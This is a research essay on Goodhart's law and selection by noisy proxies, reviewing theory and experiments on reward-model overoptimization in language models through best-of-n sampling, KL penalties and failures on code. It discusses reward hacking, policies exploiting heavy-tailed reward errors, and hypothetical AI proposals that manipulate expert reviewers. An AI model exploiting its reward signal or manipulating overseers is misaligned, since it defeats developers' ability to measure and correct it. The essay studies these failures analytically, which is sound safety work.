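Research on success in business and culture mostly suggests that selecting the most extreme performers does harm. In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) observe that noise and self-reinforcing dynamics weaken the link between ability and performance. For example, a song that happens to catch on early gets more airplay, which makes it even more popular. When luck compounds this way, the very top performers can be less able on average than those just below them, because only an unusually lucky run can carry anyone that far.

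Denrell and Fang (2010) make a similar case in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a formal model to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Careful forecasters seldom predict extreme outcomes because the evidence seldom justifies it, whereas someone who overreacts to every hint predicts many and is occasionally right. An investor who hires the person who predicted the last big hit may therefore be hiring the worse forecaster.

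The effect can also build up over time. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model agents whose performance in each period is skill plus noise, and remove some of them based on performance. The survivors' average skill can rise at first and later fall. Skill is unrelated to risk-taking in their model, so the decline cannot come from unskilled agents gambling more. These results mostly show that simple mechanisms can produce a downturn, not how often real markets for talent have reached the point where it begins.

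Online experiments are the best-known example of the opposite case. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Each result averages over a great many users, so the noise from the choice of users is very close to normal, but the effects of the changes may be far from normal. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo et al., 2020) builds a model that allows for rare changes with very large effects and applies it to experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. If most of the gain comes from these rare successes, the company should test many more ideas, each on fewer users, and accept noisier results. Picking the ideas with the largest measured effects then works well despite the noise, because a very large measured effect is probably real.

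Cunningham agrees that treatment effects are generally fat-tailed and that sampling noise is normal, but he adds a source of error that the standard figures leave out. Sometimes the test itself is broken, for instance because the software failed to record some users. He argues that such mistakes have even fatter tails than the true effects. A measured gain of 2%, give or take 1%, is therefore persuasive, while a gain of 50% with the same margin probably means that someone set up the experiment wrongly.

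Sampling noise, true effects and bugs each matter most at a different distance from the average. Close to the average, sampling noise is the main reason that a change looks better than it is. Further out, large true effects explain most results, and the measured result is nearly right. Beyond that, most results come from bugs. A company that ran ten thousand tests and launched the single best result would be choosing from this last group. Checking the top twenty results for faults would probably add more value than running another ten thousand tests.

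## When the error depends on the true value

Thin-tailed errors can still spoil selection if their distribution differs between good and bad candidates. The theorems about heavy tails exclude this case by assuming that error and value are independent. That assumption may well fail for the research funder, because ambitious projects are harder to judge and applicants with weak ideas may work harder on their presentation.

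### When value and error are jointly normal

In the mildest kind of dependence, value and error are jointly normal with covariance c. The slope Majka and El-Mhamdi give for this case has the same sign as Var(V) + c, the covariance between value and score. Stricter selection therefore keeps raising the expected value if score and value are positively correlated over all candidates, and lowers it without limit if the correlation is negative.

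Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a negative covariance between value and error raises the expected value above a given bar. A good candidate's error then tends to be unfavourable, so any candidate who clears the bar must be better than the score suggests. Their result depends on the assumption that values vary more than errors. In the funder's case errors vary more than values, and the effect reverses. The slope is 0.36 with independent errors, 0.23 with a correlation of −0.5 between value and error, and 0.41 with a correlation of +0.5.

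Even under their assumption, the advantage disappears for a chooser who keeps a fixed share of candidates. Suppose values have an SD of 8 points and errors an SD of 6. If errors are independent of values, the true values of the top 1% by score average 17.1 points above the mean of all candidates. The gap is 14.8 points if the correlation is −0.5 and 19.3 if it is +0.5. A negative covariance narrows the spread of scores, which lowers the score needed to reach the top 1%.

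According to the paper's abstract, dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when value and error are both light-tailed, but the proofs cover only jointly normal pairs. In such pairs, the average error can rise or fall with the true value, though the spread of the errors stays the same.

### When only the average candidates are noisy

Thomas and Kwa's first essay prompted a discussion of whether a more general guarantee might hold. One commenter showed that thin-tailed errors at every level of true value are not enough, even if the errors also average zero at every level.

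In the counterexample, true values are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. About two-thirds of candidates have true values between −1 and 1, and their scores have normal errors with variance 4. The scores of all other candidates, including the best and worst, are exact.

Consider a high score t. A candidate outside the band can only reach it by truly being worth t, and the frequency of such candidates falls like exp(−t²/2). A candidate inside the band needs an error of about t, and the frequency of those errors falls only like exp(−t²/8). Almost every very high scorer therefore comes from inside the band. To see which part of the band, we multiply the frequency of a true value v by the frequency of the error t − v:

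exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) × exp(tv/4) × exp(−5v²/8).

The first factor on the right is the same for all candidates with score t, and the last does not change with t. The middle factor, exp(tv/4), gives more weight to better candidates, and this effect grows with the score. At extreme scores nearly all the weight is at the top of the band, so the expected true value tends to 1. The commenter had guessed that it would tend to 0, the average of the whole population.

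| Score | Expected true value | If every error had variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.0 |

The expected value peaks at about 0.91 for a score of 1.8 and does not return to that level until the score reaches about 50. A chooser would never notice this recovery, because a score that high would require an error of more than 24 SDs.

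In the last column, all the errors are as large as those in the band, and the expected value rises without limit. Removing the errors from the best candidates therefore made strict selection worse, even though it raised the overall correlation between score and value from 0.45 to 0.52. The commenter concluded that the good result for thin-tailed errors is fragile, because it requires the scores to overrate good candidates as often as mediocre ones.

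### The widest errors win

*Whether or Where?* proves a result for normal errors that average zero but whose spread varies with the true value. Suppose the true values lie in a limited range, and the spread changes smoothly across that range and is largest at a single point. Then, as the score rises, the expected true value approaches that point. If the true value there is low, selecting for extreme scores picks bad candidates, possibly worse than a random pick.

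Suppose the funder has equal numbers of two kinds of proposal. The weak kind is worth 40 points and its errors have an SD of 12. The strong kind is worth 60 and its errors have an SD of 6. At a score of 70, the strong kind is about 11 times as common as the weak kind. At about 82 the two are equally common. At 98 the weak kind is about 2,200 times as common, because a weak proposal needs an error of 4.8 SDs to score that high and a strong one needs an error of 6.3 SDs.

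The reason lies in how the terms grow with the score s. The logarithm of the chance that a candidate with value v and error spread σ reaches s contains the terms

−s²/(2σ²) + sv/σ².

If every candidate has the same σ, the first term is the same for all of them, and the second term favours the highest v. If σ varies, the first term grows with the square of the score and eventually outweighs any advantage in v.

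When several true values tie for the widest spread of errors, the second term breaks the tie in favour of the best of them. This is why the limit in the counterexample is 1, the top of the noisy band. The same happens when errors are proportional to the absolute value and the range is symmetric around zero, because the best and worst candidates then have equally wide errors. Simulations of that case in *Whether or Where?* showed no downturn. If the range extends further below zero than above it, the worst candidates have the widest errors, and extreme selection ends up picking them.

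In the simulations where the winner did worse than a random candidate, the true values were uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. The errors were normal, but about 7.4 times as wide for the worst candidates as for the best. At a correlation of 0.5 between score and true value, the winner's average true value peaked with only 4 candidates and was 1.94 lower with 512. Since no candidate's true value exceeds 1.73, the winner's average with 512 candidates was below 0.

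The peak came later at higher correlations, at 6 candidates for a correlation of 0.6, 12 for 0.7 and 32 for 0.8. At 0.8 the drop was still 0.60, although the ranking accuracy (the share of candidate pairs that the score orders correctly) was 0.83, which most people would consider good. At 0.9 and 0.95, the winner's value did not clearly fall within 512 candidates, though the theorem implies that it eventually must.

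The simulations also covered the reverse pattern, in which the best candidates had the widest errors. The winner's value was then highest at 512 candidates for every correlation. So if reviewers disagree mainly about the funder's best projects, that doesn't undermine strict selection and may even help. If ambitious projects are hard to judge, strict selection will favour them, and whether the funder gains depends on whether they are better than the rest.

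### Errors that pass the usual checks

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it is not enough for a funder to check that past errors average zero and have the same spread for good and bad projects. In their construction, the true value is at most 0 and averages −1, and lower values become exponentially rarer without any lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value. Half of the time it is a fixed negative amount, and otherwise it is a positive draw from a power law whose tail exponent is 4 for the best candidates and falls towards 3 for the worst.

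A slightly heavier error tail for worse candidates is enough to make the expected true value of those selected fall without limit as the bar rises. Very bad candidates are rare, but their chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than that of better candidates, so raising the bar far enough always shifts selection toward worse ones.

The fall is very slow, however. Bad candidates are rarer but have heavier error tails, and balancing the two implies that the most common true value among candidates above a bar u is about 1 − √(ln u). That is −2 when the bar is about 8,100 times the SD of the true values, and reaching −9 would take a bar of about 10⁴³ times the SD. The construction proves that checking averages and variances cannot rule out unlimited harm, but a funder with 1,000 proposals will never see harm on that scale.

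In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the average true value of the selected candidates falls much faster as the bar rises. True values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the worst possible value is 0. The errors always raise a candidate's score and tend to be larger for worse candidates. Across all candidates, the errors follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and exponent α. The average true value above a high bar u is then about (m/u)^α, which falls to 0 as u rises. Independent errors can never drive the average down to the worst possible value.

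Even here the overall correlation can look healthy. With m = 1 and α = 3 it is 0.65, slightly better than the funder's.

The paper emphasises that the value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail (a larger α). That is true at a given bar, but (m/u)^α is also the share of candidates whose error exceeds u. Once errors dominate, the average value depends only on how strict the selection is. The top one in a million candidates are worth about a millionth on average, whether α is 2 or 3.

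El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system in which the dependence comes from feedback. A recommendation algorithm repeatedly adjusts its content in the direction a user asks for, while the user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure used to select the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539.

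The definition of satisfaction probably explains part of this large gap. The user's satisfaction in each round depends on the inverse square of the distance between the content and their current taste, with a tiny constant added to the squared distance. A single near-perfect match can therefore be worth almost 100,000, more than the best version's total, and a small mistake about the drift can prevent that match. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that their example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

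### Right and wrong answers

The rule about spreads has a simple form when there are only two levels of value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a language model that writes n answers to a question, each verifiably right or wrong. A reward model, which is a second model trained to score answers, then picks the highest-scoring one. Selection succeeds if the best-scoring right answer outscores every wrong answer.

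If both groups have normally distributed scores, the average scores determine whether picking the better of two answers beats taking one at random, and the spreads determine what happens when n is very large. This gives four combinations:

| | Right answers have the wider spread | Wrong answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers score higher on average | Accuracy improves towards 100% | Accuracy improves, then falls towards zero |
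| Wrong answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then improves towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the top right cell reward hacking. The reward model would look useful in a test on pairs of answers, because right answers usually score higher than wrong ones. The bottom left cell is the opposite case, where the reward model does worse than chance on pairs but picks well from a large enough pool.

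The point where the wrong answers catch up follows from a standard approximation. The highest of n normal scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) SDs above the average. Let right and wrong answers have average scores μ_R and μ_W and SDs σ_R and σ_W. Setting the two highest scores equal gives

μ_R + σ_R√(2 ln n) = μ_W + σ_W√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_R − μ_W)² / (2(σ_W − σ_R)²)).

If the averages differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the SDs differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Halving the difference between the SDs quadruples the exponent in n*, so a small error in estimating the SDs changes n* greatly.

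Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the best number of answers. The next table shows how rough it is. We assume that half of all answers are right, and that scores average 1 with an SD of 1 for right answers and average 0 for wrong answers.

| Answers sampled | Accuracy if wrong answers have an SD of 1.5 (n* ≈ 7) | Accuracy if they have an SD of 1.25 (n* ≈ 3,000) |
|---|---|---|
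| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 64% | 70% |
| 30 | 56% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 63% |

With the larger gap, accuracy peaks at around 5 answers, close to n*. With the smaller gap, it peaks at around 30, a hundredth of n*, although the selected answer is still right more often than not at 3,000. The approximation overstates how far out the highest score lies, so the wrong answers appear to catch up sooner than they do. Accuracy also starts to fall long before the wrong answers catch up. With the smaller gap, generating about 3,000 answers, as n* suggests, would give a worse result than generating 5.

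Even when the scores of right answers have the wider spread, the chance of picking a wrong answer can fall slowly as the number of answers, n, grows. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, this chance shrinks only roughly as a power of n. If someone could check every answer, the chance of missing a right one would shrink exponentially with n.

*Whether or Where?* extends the comparison beyond normal scores. If wrong answers have the heavier tail, the top-scoring answer will almost always be wrong with enough candidates, even if right answers usually score higher. If the two tails have the same shape, the top answer will come from the group with the wider spread. The difference in average score decides the outcome only if both shape and spread match.

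### Are real errors independent?

A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's theorem praised the use of mathematics but found it implausible that the error is independent of the true value in the cases that worry people most. A proxy usually tracks the value in the ordinary situations that led someone to choose it, but elsewhere the two may be unrelated or even move in opposite directions. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they would not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than humans. Similarly, an expert will normally judge an AI safety proposal soundly, but perhaps not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

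In their essay, Thomas and Kwa recommended having either a reason to believe that the errors are light-tailed or an explanation of why dependence, or the way training works, would help. Another commenter argued that if independence is unrealistic, the first option is worth little, which leaves only the second.

Thomas and Kwa had already called independence a strong assumption. In the discussion, one reply predicted similar results under much weaker assumptions and welcomed theorems about dependent errors. Kwa explained that they wanted to study the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, which led naturally to independent errors. Others had already formalised how pursuing one goal can harm another, and he thought it more interesting that things can go wrong even without such a connection. He agreed that the extremal variant is more important overall, but said they had not found a simple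 assumption about dependence that would produce unlimited harm.

This reply defends the pessimistic theorem well. If independent heavy-tailed errors can already wipe out the gains from selection, a critic who thinks real errors are worse has no reason to reject the warning. But the reply does not defend the optimistic half, which says that thin-tailed errors are safe. The noisy-band counterexample satisfies every condition except independence, and the gains there stay below 1 however strict the selection.

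The simple assumption Kwa was looking for may also exist, at least for values with a lower limit. Normally distributed errors that vary most among the worst candidates are enough to drive selection to the bottom of the range. The reviewer's example of proposals seems to fit, because most bad proposals get low ratings but a few manipulative ones might be rated extremely high, so ratings vary more among bad proposals than among good ones.

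How much this matters depends on the pool. Among 1,000 proposals by ordinary applicants, perhaps none could manipulate an expert reviewer, and the errors could be close to independent of the true values. A much larger pool, or one written by a system far more persuasive than people, is more likely to contain a few proposals that could. A correlation measured on the first pool would therefore not be evidence about the second.

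A chooser who can verify answers does not need to know whether the errors are independent. *Whether or Where?* shows that the odds that an answer with a given score is right equal the overall odds multiplied by the ratio of how often right answers get that score to how often wrong ones do. This holds for any kind of error. The funder could estimate the ratio near the top by following up a sample of its highest-rated projects. In the reviewer's example of the manipulative proposal, the expert's opinion is both the score and the only check, so a second look would not reveal the error.

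## Evidence from language models ranked by reward models

The research funder seldom learns what a rejected proposal would have been worth, but people who build language models can more easily check the answers they reject. A model can write thousands of answers to one question, a reward model can score them all, and for mathematics or coding problems a program can check which ones are right. These experiments show how well behaved real errors are and what happens when the population of candidates changes.

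### Choosing answers and training on them

Developers use reward models in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling, described earlier, leaves the language model unchanged, so the population of answers it selects from stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely, so the population changes at every step.

To measure how far either method moves from the original model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model writes an answer y with probability P₀(y), and the new procedure produces it with probability P(y), then

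KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / P₀(y)).

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new procedure produces. It is zero if nothing has changed and is measured in nats.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the original model's answers wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

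KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The best of 10 samples is 1.4 nats from the original model, the best of 1,000 is 5.9 nats away, and the best of 60,000 is 10.0 nats away.

Picking the best of n answers multiplies the probability of any given answer by at most n, so an answer that the model writes once in a trillion times will almost never appear in 1,000 draws. Training has no such limit, so a trained model could write that answer every time, at a KL divergence of 27.6 nats from the original model. That answer may be unlike anything the reward model was trained to score.

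### A true score that rises and then falls

Selecting answers with a reward model, or training a language model against one, can eventually make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this happens. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected or trained against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

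With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and V the average gold score above the original model's, two formulas fitted the curves well:

- best-of-n sampling: V = d × (A − B × d)
- reinforcement learning: V = d × (A − B × ln d)

A and B are constants that depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

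The best-of-n formula is a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence, so the gold score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak. If the peak came at 3 nats (roughly the best of 54), the gain would be gone at 12 nats (the best of about 440,000). The reinforcement-learning formula gives a slower decline, with the gain gone at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

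Regression to the mean explains the A in these formulas. The highest of n normal draws lies about 1.30 × d standard deviations above the average for n = 10, and 1.36 × d for n = 1,000,000. If score and true value were jointly normal, the winner's average true value would therefore rise almost linearly with d, but less steeply than its score. Gao and colleagues derive the same regression formula as before and show that it holds approximately for non-normal errors, as long as the true values are normal and the errors stay within narrow limits.

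"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" points out that if this were the only effect, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Since the gold score fell, either the errors broke the assumptions of the derivation or another variant of Goodhart's law was involved. The paper attributes B mostly to the extremal variant, because stronger selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, the reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher, and may keep doing so when answers are already too long.

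The fall under best-of-n sampling is more informative for the optimistic argument because selection does not change the population of candidates, so a shift in that population cannot explain the fall. Either the distribution of the reward model's errors had the wrong shape for the argument, or the errors depended on how good the answer was, but the fitted curves do not show which.

Training used far more KL divergence than selection for the same gain, partly because training can change a model in ways that don't affect the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, and training reached the higher peak. So changing the population of outputs through training did no extra harm in this experiment. They caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

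"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also estimates the gain from pausing to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If A and B stay the same in every round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add B × d × ln k to the final gold score. Retraining does not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary regression to the mean.

One weakness of this evidence is that the gold model is itself a proxy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 of the language model's answers, and its gold score was 0.48. The highest-ranked of 100 answers described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The highest-ranked of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, even though a sponge is the answer to the riddle.

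The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers as the true value. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, but a parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact form of the decline is less certain than the decline itself.

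### How much selection the training data can support

Newer experiments suggest how far selection can go before the peak. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000.

Their theory treats the true values of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to the gain in average true value. A procedure at KL divergence K from the original model can gain at most σ√(2K), however cleverly it chooses. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of the answers are relevant to a given question, the chooser can at best pick the top one of about 2pM. Combining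 the limits gives

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

A developer with more comparisons can therefore use a larger KL divergence, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is roughly ln n, so the sensible n grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test this, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions and found the peak gold score for each reward model. For the smallest reward models, the predicted form, a straight line in √(ln M), explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, and the two closest fits could be told apart only for the larger reward models with error-free labels. When a third of the labels were wrong, the predicted form still explained about 95%.

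This fits the thin-tailed picture fairly well, since the best achievable gain grew much as it would for a chooser picking among normal draws. But the law describes only the height of the peak, not the fall beyond it. The theory predicts no fall because its proxy is the best possible estimate of the true value given the comparisons. That estimate is already shrunk, in the sense used for the optimizer's curse, so selecting harder on it cannot do harm. Real reward models are not guaranteed to have this property. The experiments also used only fixed pools of answers, and no one trained a model on the scores.

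### What a KL penalty cannot prevent

Developers who train on a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, hoping to stay close to the answers for which the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely when the scores are heavy-tailed, because there are then policies that combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

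The proof works by making extremely high scores much more common, though still rare. Suppose the original model's scores follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 3 and a minimum of 1, so one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. A new model writes such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 150, or 170 standard deviations. The KL divergence is 0.003 nats, about a sixtieth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If those huge scores are entirely due to error, the new model is no more useful than the original. If the original scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08 standard deviations.

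The theorem for scores also applies to language models because they generate text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

If errors and true values are independent and both light-tailed, and the true values have no ceiling, the average true value under the best penalised policy grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. A KL penalty is enough in this case. Unlike the first result, this one requires independence.

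The KL penalty fails with heavy tails because it takes only the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. The chi-squared divergence, used in the earlier bound by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, squares that ratio. For the model in the example it is about 10¹⁰, so any reasonable cap on it would exclude the model. For best-of-n sampling it equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which limits the winner's average error to (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations above the mean error, however heavy the tail, as long as the error has a finite variance. That limit is 2.1 standard deviations for the best of 10 and 22 for the best of 1,000.

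The theorem shows that a harmful policy exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, and perhaps the true value too. They are more worried about training with a fixed cap on the KL divergence. In their toy model, an AI system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the average score is large, the system loses less by giving up quality than by exploiting less often, so they expect its true value to end up near the starting level.

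### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues then tested two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and another 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution and included one outlier, which the researchers call ambiguous. They give the Llama result more weight because nobody would start from a model that writes random tokens.

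Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also ran a search that alters a text token by token to raise its score. The best text it found scored only 2.24, and Llama's probability of writing it was about 1 in 10⁵⁸². A model that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, yet its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. The same KL divergence would allow keeping only the best of every 630,000 answers, which would raise the average far more.

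These scores are consistent with light-tailed errors but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. A sum can be light-tailed even when both its parts are heavy-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unusual. They also expect that errors in practice depend on the true value, and that future reward models could be heavy-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked so well.

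Their doubt about independence seems justified, because Starling 7B-alpha did very badly in a later test that compared its scores with the correctness of the answers.

### Failures in code

The later test is in *Whether or Where?*, which builds on work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025). Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers that outscore a fraction u of the model's answers. The winner of n then has an average true value of

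V_n = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1. One more candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best, so its effect depends mostly on how Q changes around u = n/(n + 1). If Q rises up to some point and then falls all the way to the top, V_n must also rise to a single peak and fall. That is the case Khalaf and colleagues studied. The first n at which another candidate no longer helps is then the best n.

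The researchers took a public collection of questions in five areas: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Four language models from 2024 had written the answers, and each pool held 32 answers by one model to one question. Thirteen reward models scored every answer, giving 65 combinations of area and reward model. For each combination, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers in a pool with that of all 32.

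In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four were at least as accurate as the rest. All six exceptions were in code. The table lists them, with the share of answer pairs each reward model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |
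| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of the six ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so a developer would have done better to ignore their scores and pick an answer at random. The optimistic argument does not apply to them, because it requires score and value to be positively correlated. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise and fall, and it was barely better than chance to begin with. Nemotron is by far the largest of the thirteen, so size did not prevent failure either.

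The failures depended on which language model wrote the code. Eurus's top four answers were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models also did well on code from some language models and badly on code from others. Testing a reward model on one language model's code would have given a developer little idea of how it would do on another's.

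The wrong programs that got top scores looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include documentation. These differences do not prove that polish caused the high scores. To check the method, the researchers added a crude scorer that rewards long answers, and it failed in all five areas.

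They also tested a cap on the number of candidates, using half of the questions to decide whether and where to set it and the other half to test whether it helped. For the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with always picking the best of 32. Over all 65 combinations it gained 0.85 points, because most reward models needed no cap. The accuracy of the top four was a very good predictor of where a cap would help. The share of pairs ranked correctly did almost as well, and the difference was too small to tell from chance. In this data, a developer could have spotted nearly all the problems using that share, which is the ordinary measure of a reward model's quality.

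### From 64 answers to 4

A more controlled experiment in *Whether or Where?* held the answers fixed and changed only what the reward models could read. The language model Qwen2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

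When the reward models were given the question, accuracy never clearly fell as the number of answers, n, grew to 256. Seven of the eight curves peaked before 256, but the largest drop after the peak was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy stopped improving, in several cases after 12 to 24 answers.

The exception was the reward model Tulu 3 8B when it scored MATH-500 answers without being given the questions. The best number of answers to choose from, n, fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy had dropped 6.0 points by n = 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average when it was given the question, but 3.1 points less accurate when it wasn't. The share of pairs it ranked correctly fell from 74% to 58%.

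Two further tests count against the explanation that a reward model cannot judge an answer without the question. With "[Question omitted]" in place of the question, Tulu's best n was 96 and accuracy did not clearly fall. With each answer paired with the wrong question, accuracy peaked at n = 16 and again did not clearly fall. In the version that failed, the answer was in the position normally used for a user's message, and this unusual layout may have caused the failure. If so, this is an extremal failure, since Tulu was scoring a kind of input that was not in its training data. The top-scoring answers in that version were shorter and less likely to contain a final result.

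Yano and colleagues also tested their theory of right and wrong answers, described earlier, on real reward-model scores. They report results consistent with their predictions, including accuracy that rises and then falls. They also propose a way to stop before accuracy falls without knowing which answers are right. The method fits two normal curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and computes the point at which wrong answers should catch up. It would probably swap the two groups in the four code cases where wrong answers usually outscored right ones, so it is likely to be least reliable where the reward model is worst.

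### What a pool of n answers cannot show

None of these experiments can rule out a fall beyond the largest n they tried. Suppose a reward model works well except for the top fraction δ of its scores, which all go to wrong answers. This defect affects the result only if the winner lands in that top fraction, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ,

which is close to nδ while n is much smaller than 1/δ. *Whether or Where?* proves that two reward models that differ only in their top fraction δ cannot differ in the winner's accuracy by more than this. The table applies it to a defect in the top 1 in 10,000 scores.

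| Largest n | Experiment | Chance that the winner is in the top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Thirteen reward models, five areas | 0.3% |
| 256 | MATH-500 | 2.5% |
| 8,192 | Aouad and colleagues | 56% |
| 60,000 | Gao and colleagues | 99.8% |

In the test of thirteen reward models, such a defect could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, far too little to notice. The 59 combinations that passed are therefore safe for a developer who picks the best of 32, but passing is only weak evidence that they are safe for picking the best of 10,000. Tail measurements are limited in the same way, because only one or two of the 16,000 texts that Llama wrote for Starling would lie in the top 1 in 10,000.

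Larger pools of answers add less evidence about extreme scores than their size suggests. With 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, the best-of-8,192 result depends on only 128 answers, the top scorer for each question. A developer studying extreme scores could draw far more answers to fewer questions and check only the highest scorers, since scoring an answer usually takes much less effort than checking it.

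Even this would be weak evidence about heavy training. Training that moves a model 30 nats of KL divergence from its starting point moves it about as far as choosing the best of 30 trillion answers would. The comparison is loose, because some of the KL divergence from training comes from changes that do not affect the score. But by then the reward model may be scoring answers that no sample from the original model would have contained.

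## What the argument shows about AI risk

Developers cannot write down everything people want, so they train AI systems on imperfect measures of it. One common worry is that, because of Goodhart's law, any such imperfection will lead to disaster once a system is capable enough. The optimistic argument seems to answer this worry. If choosing by a noisy proxy loses only part of the achievable value, an AI system with slightly wrong goals might deprive humanity of only part of a good future.

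The people who worked out the mathematics made only conditional claims. In *How much do you believe your results*, Neyman wrote of medical trials, "The better the performance, the better the expected quality", and then showed that this can fail when the noise levels are unknown. Thomas and Kwa conclude in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that optimising an imperfect proxy is "sometimes fine and sometimes doomed, depending on your distribution".

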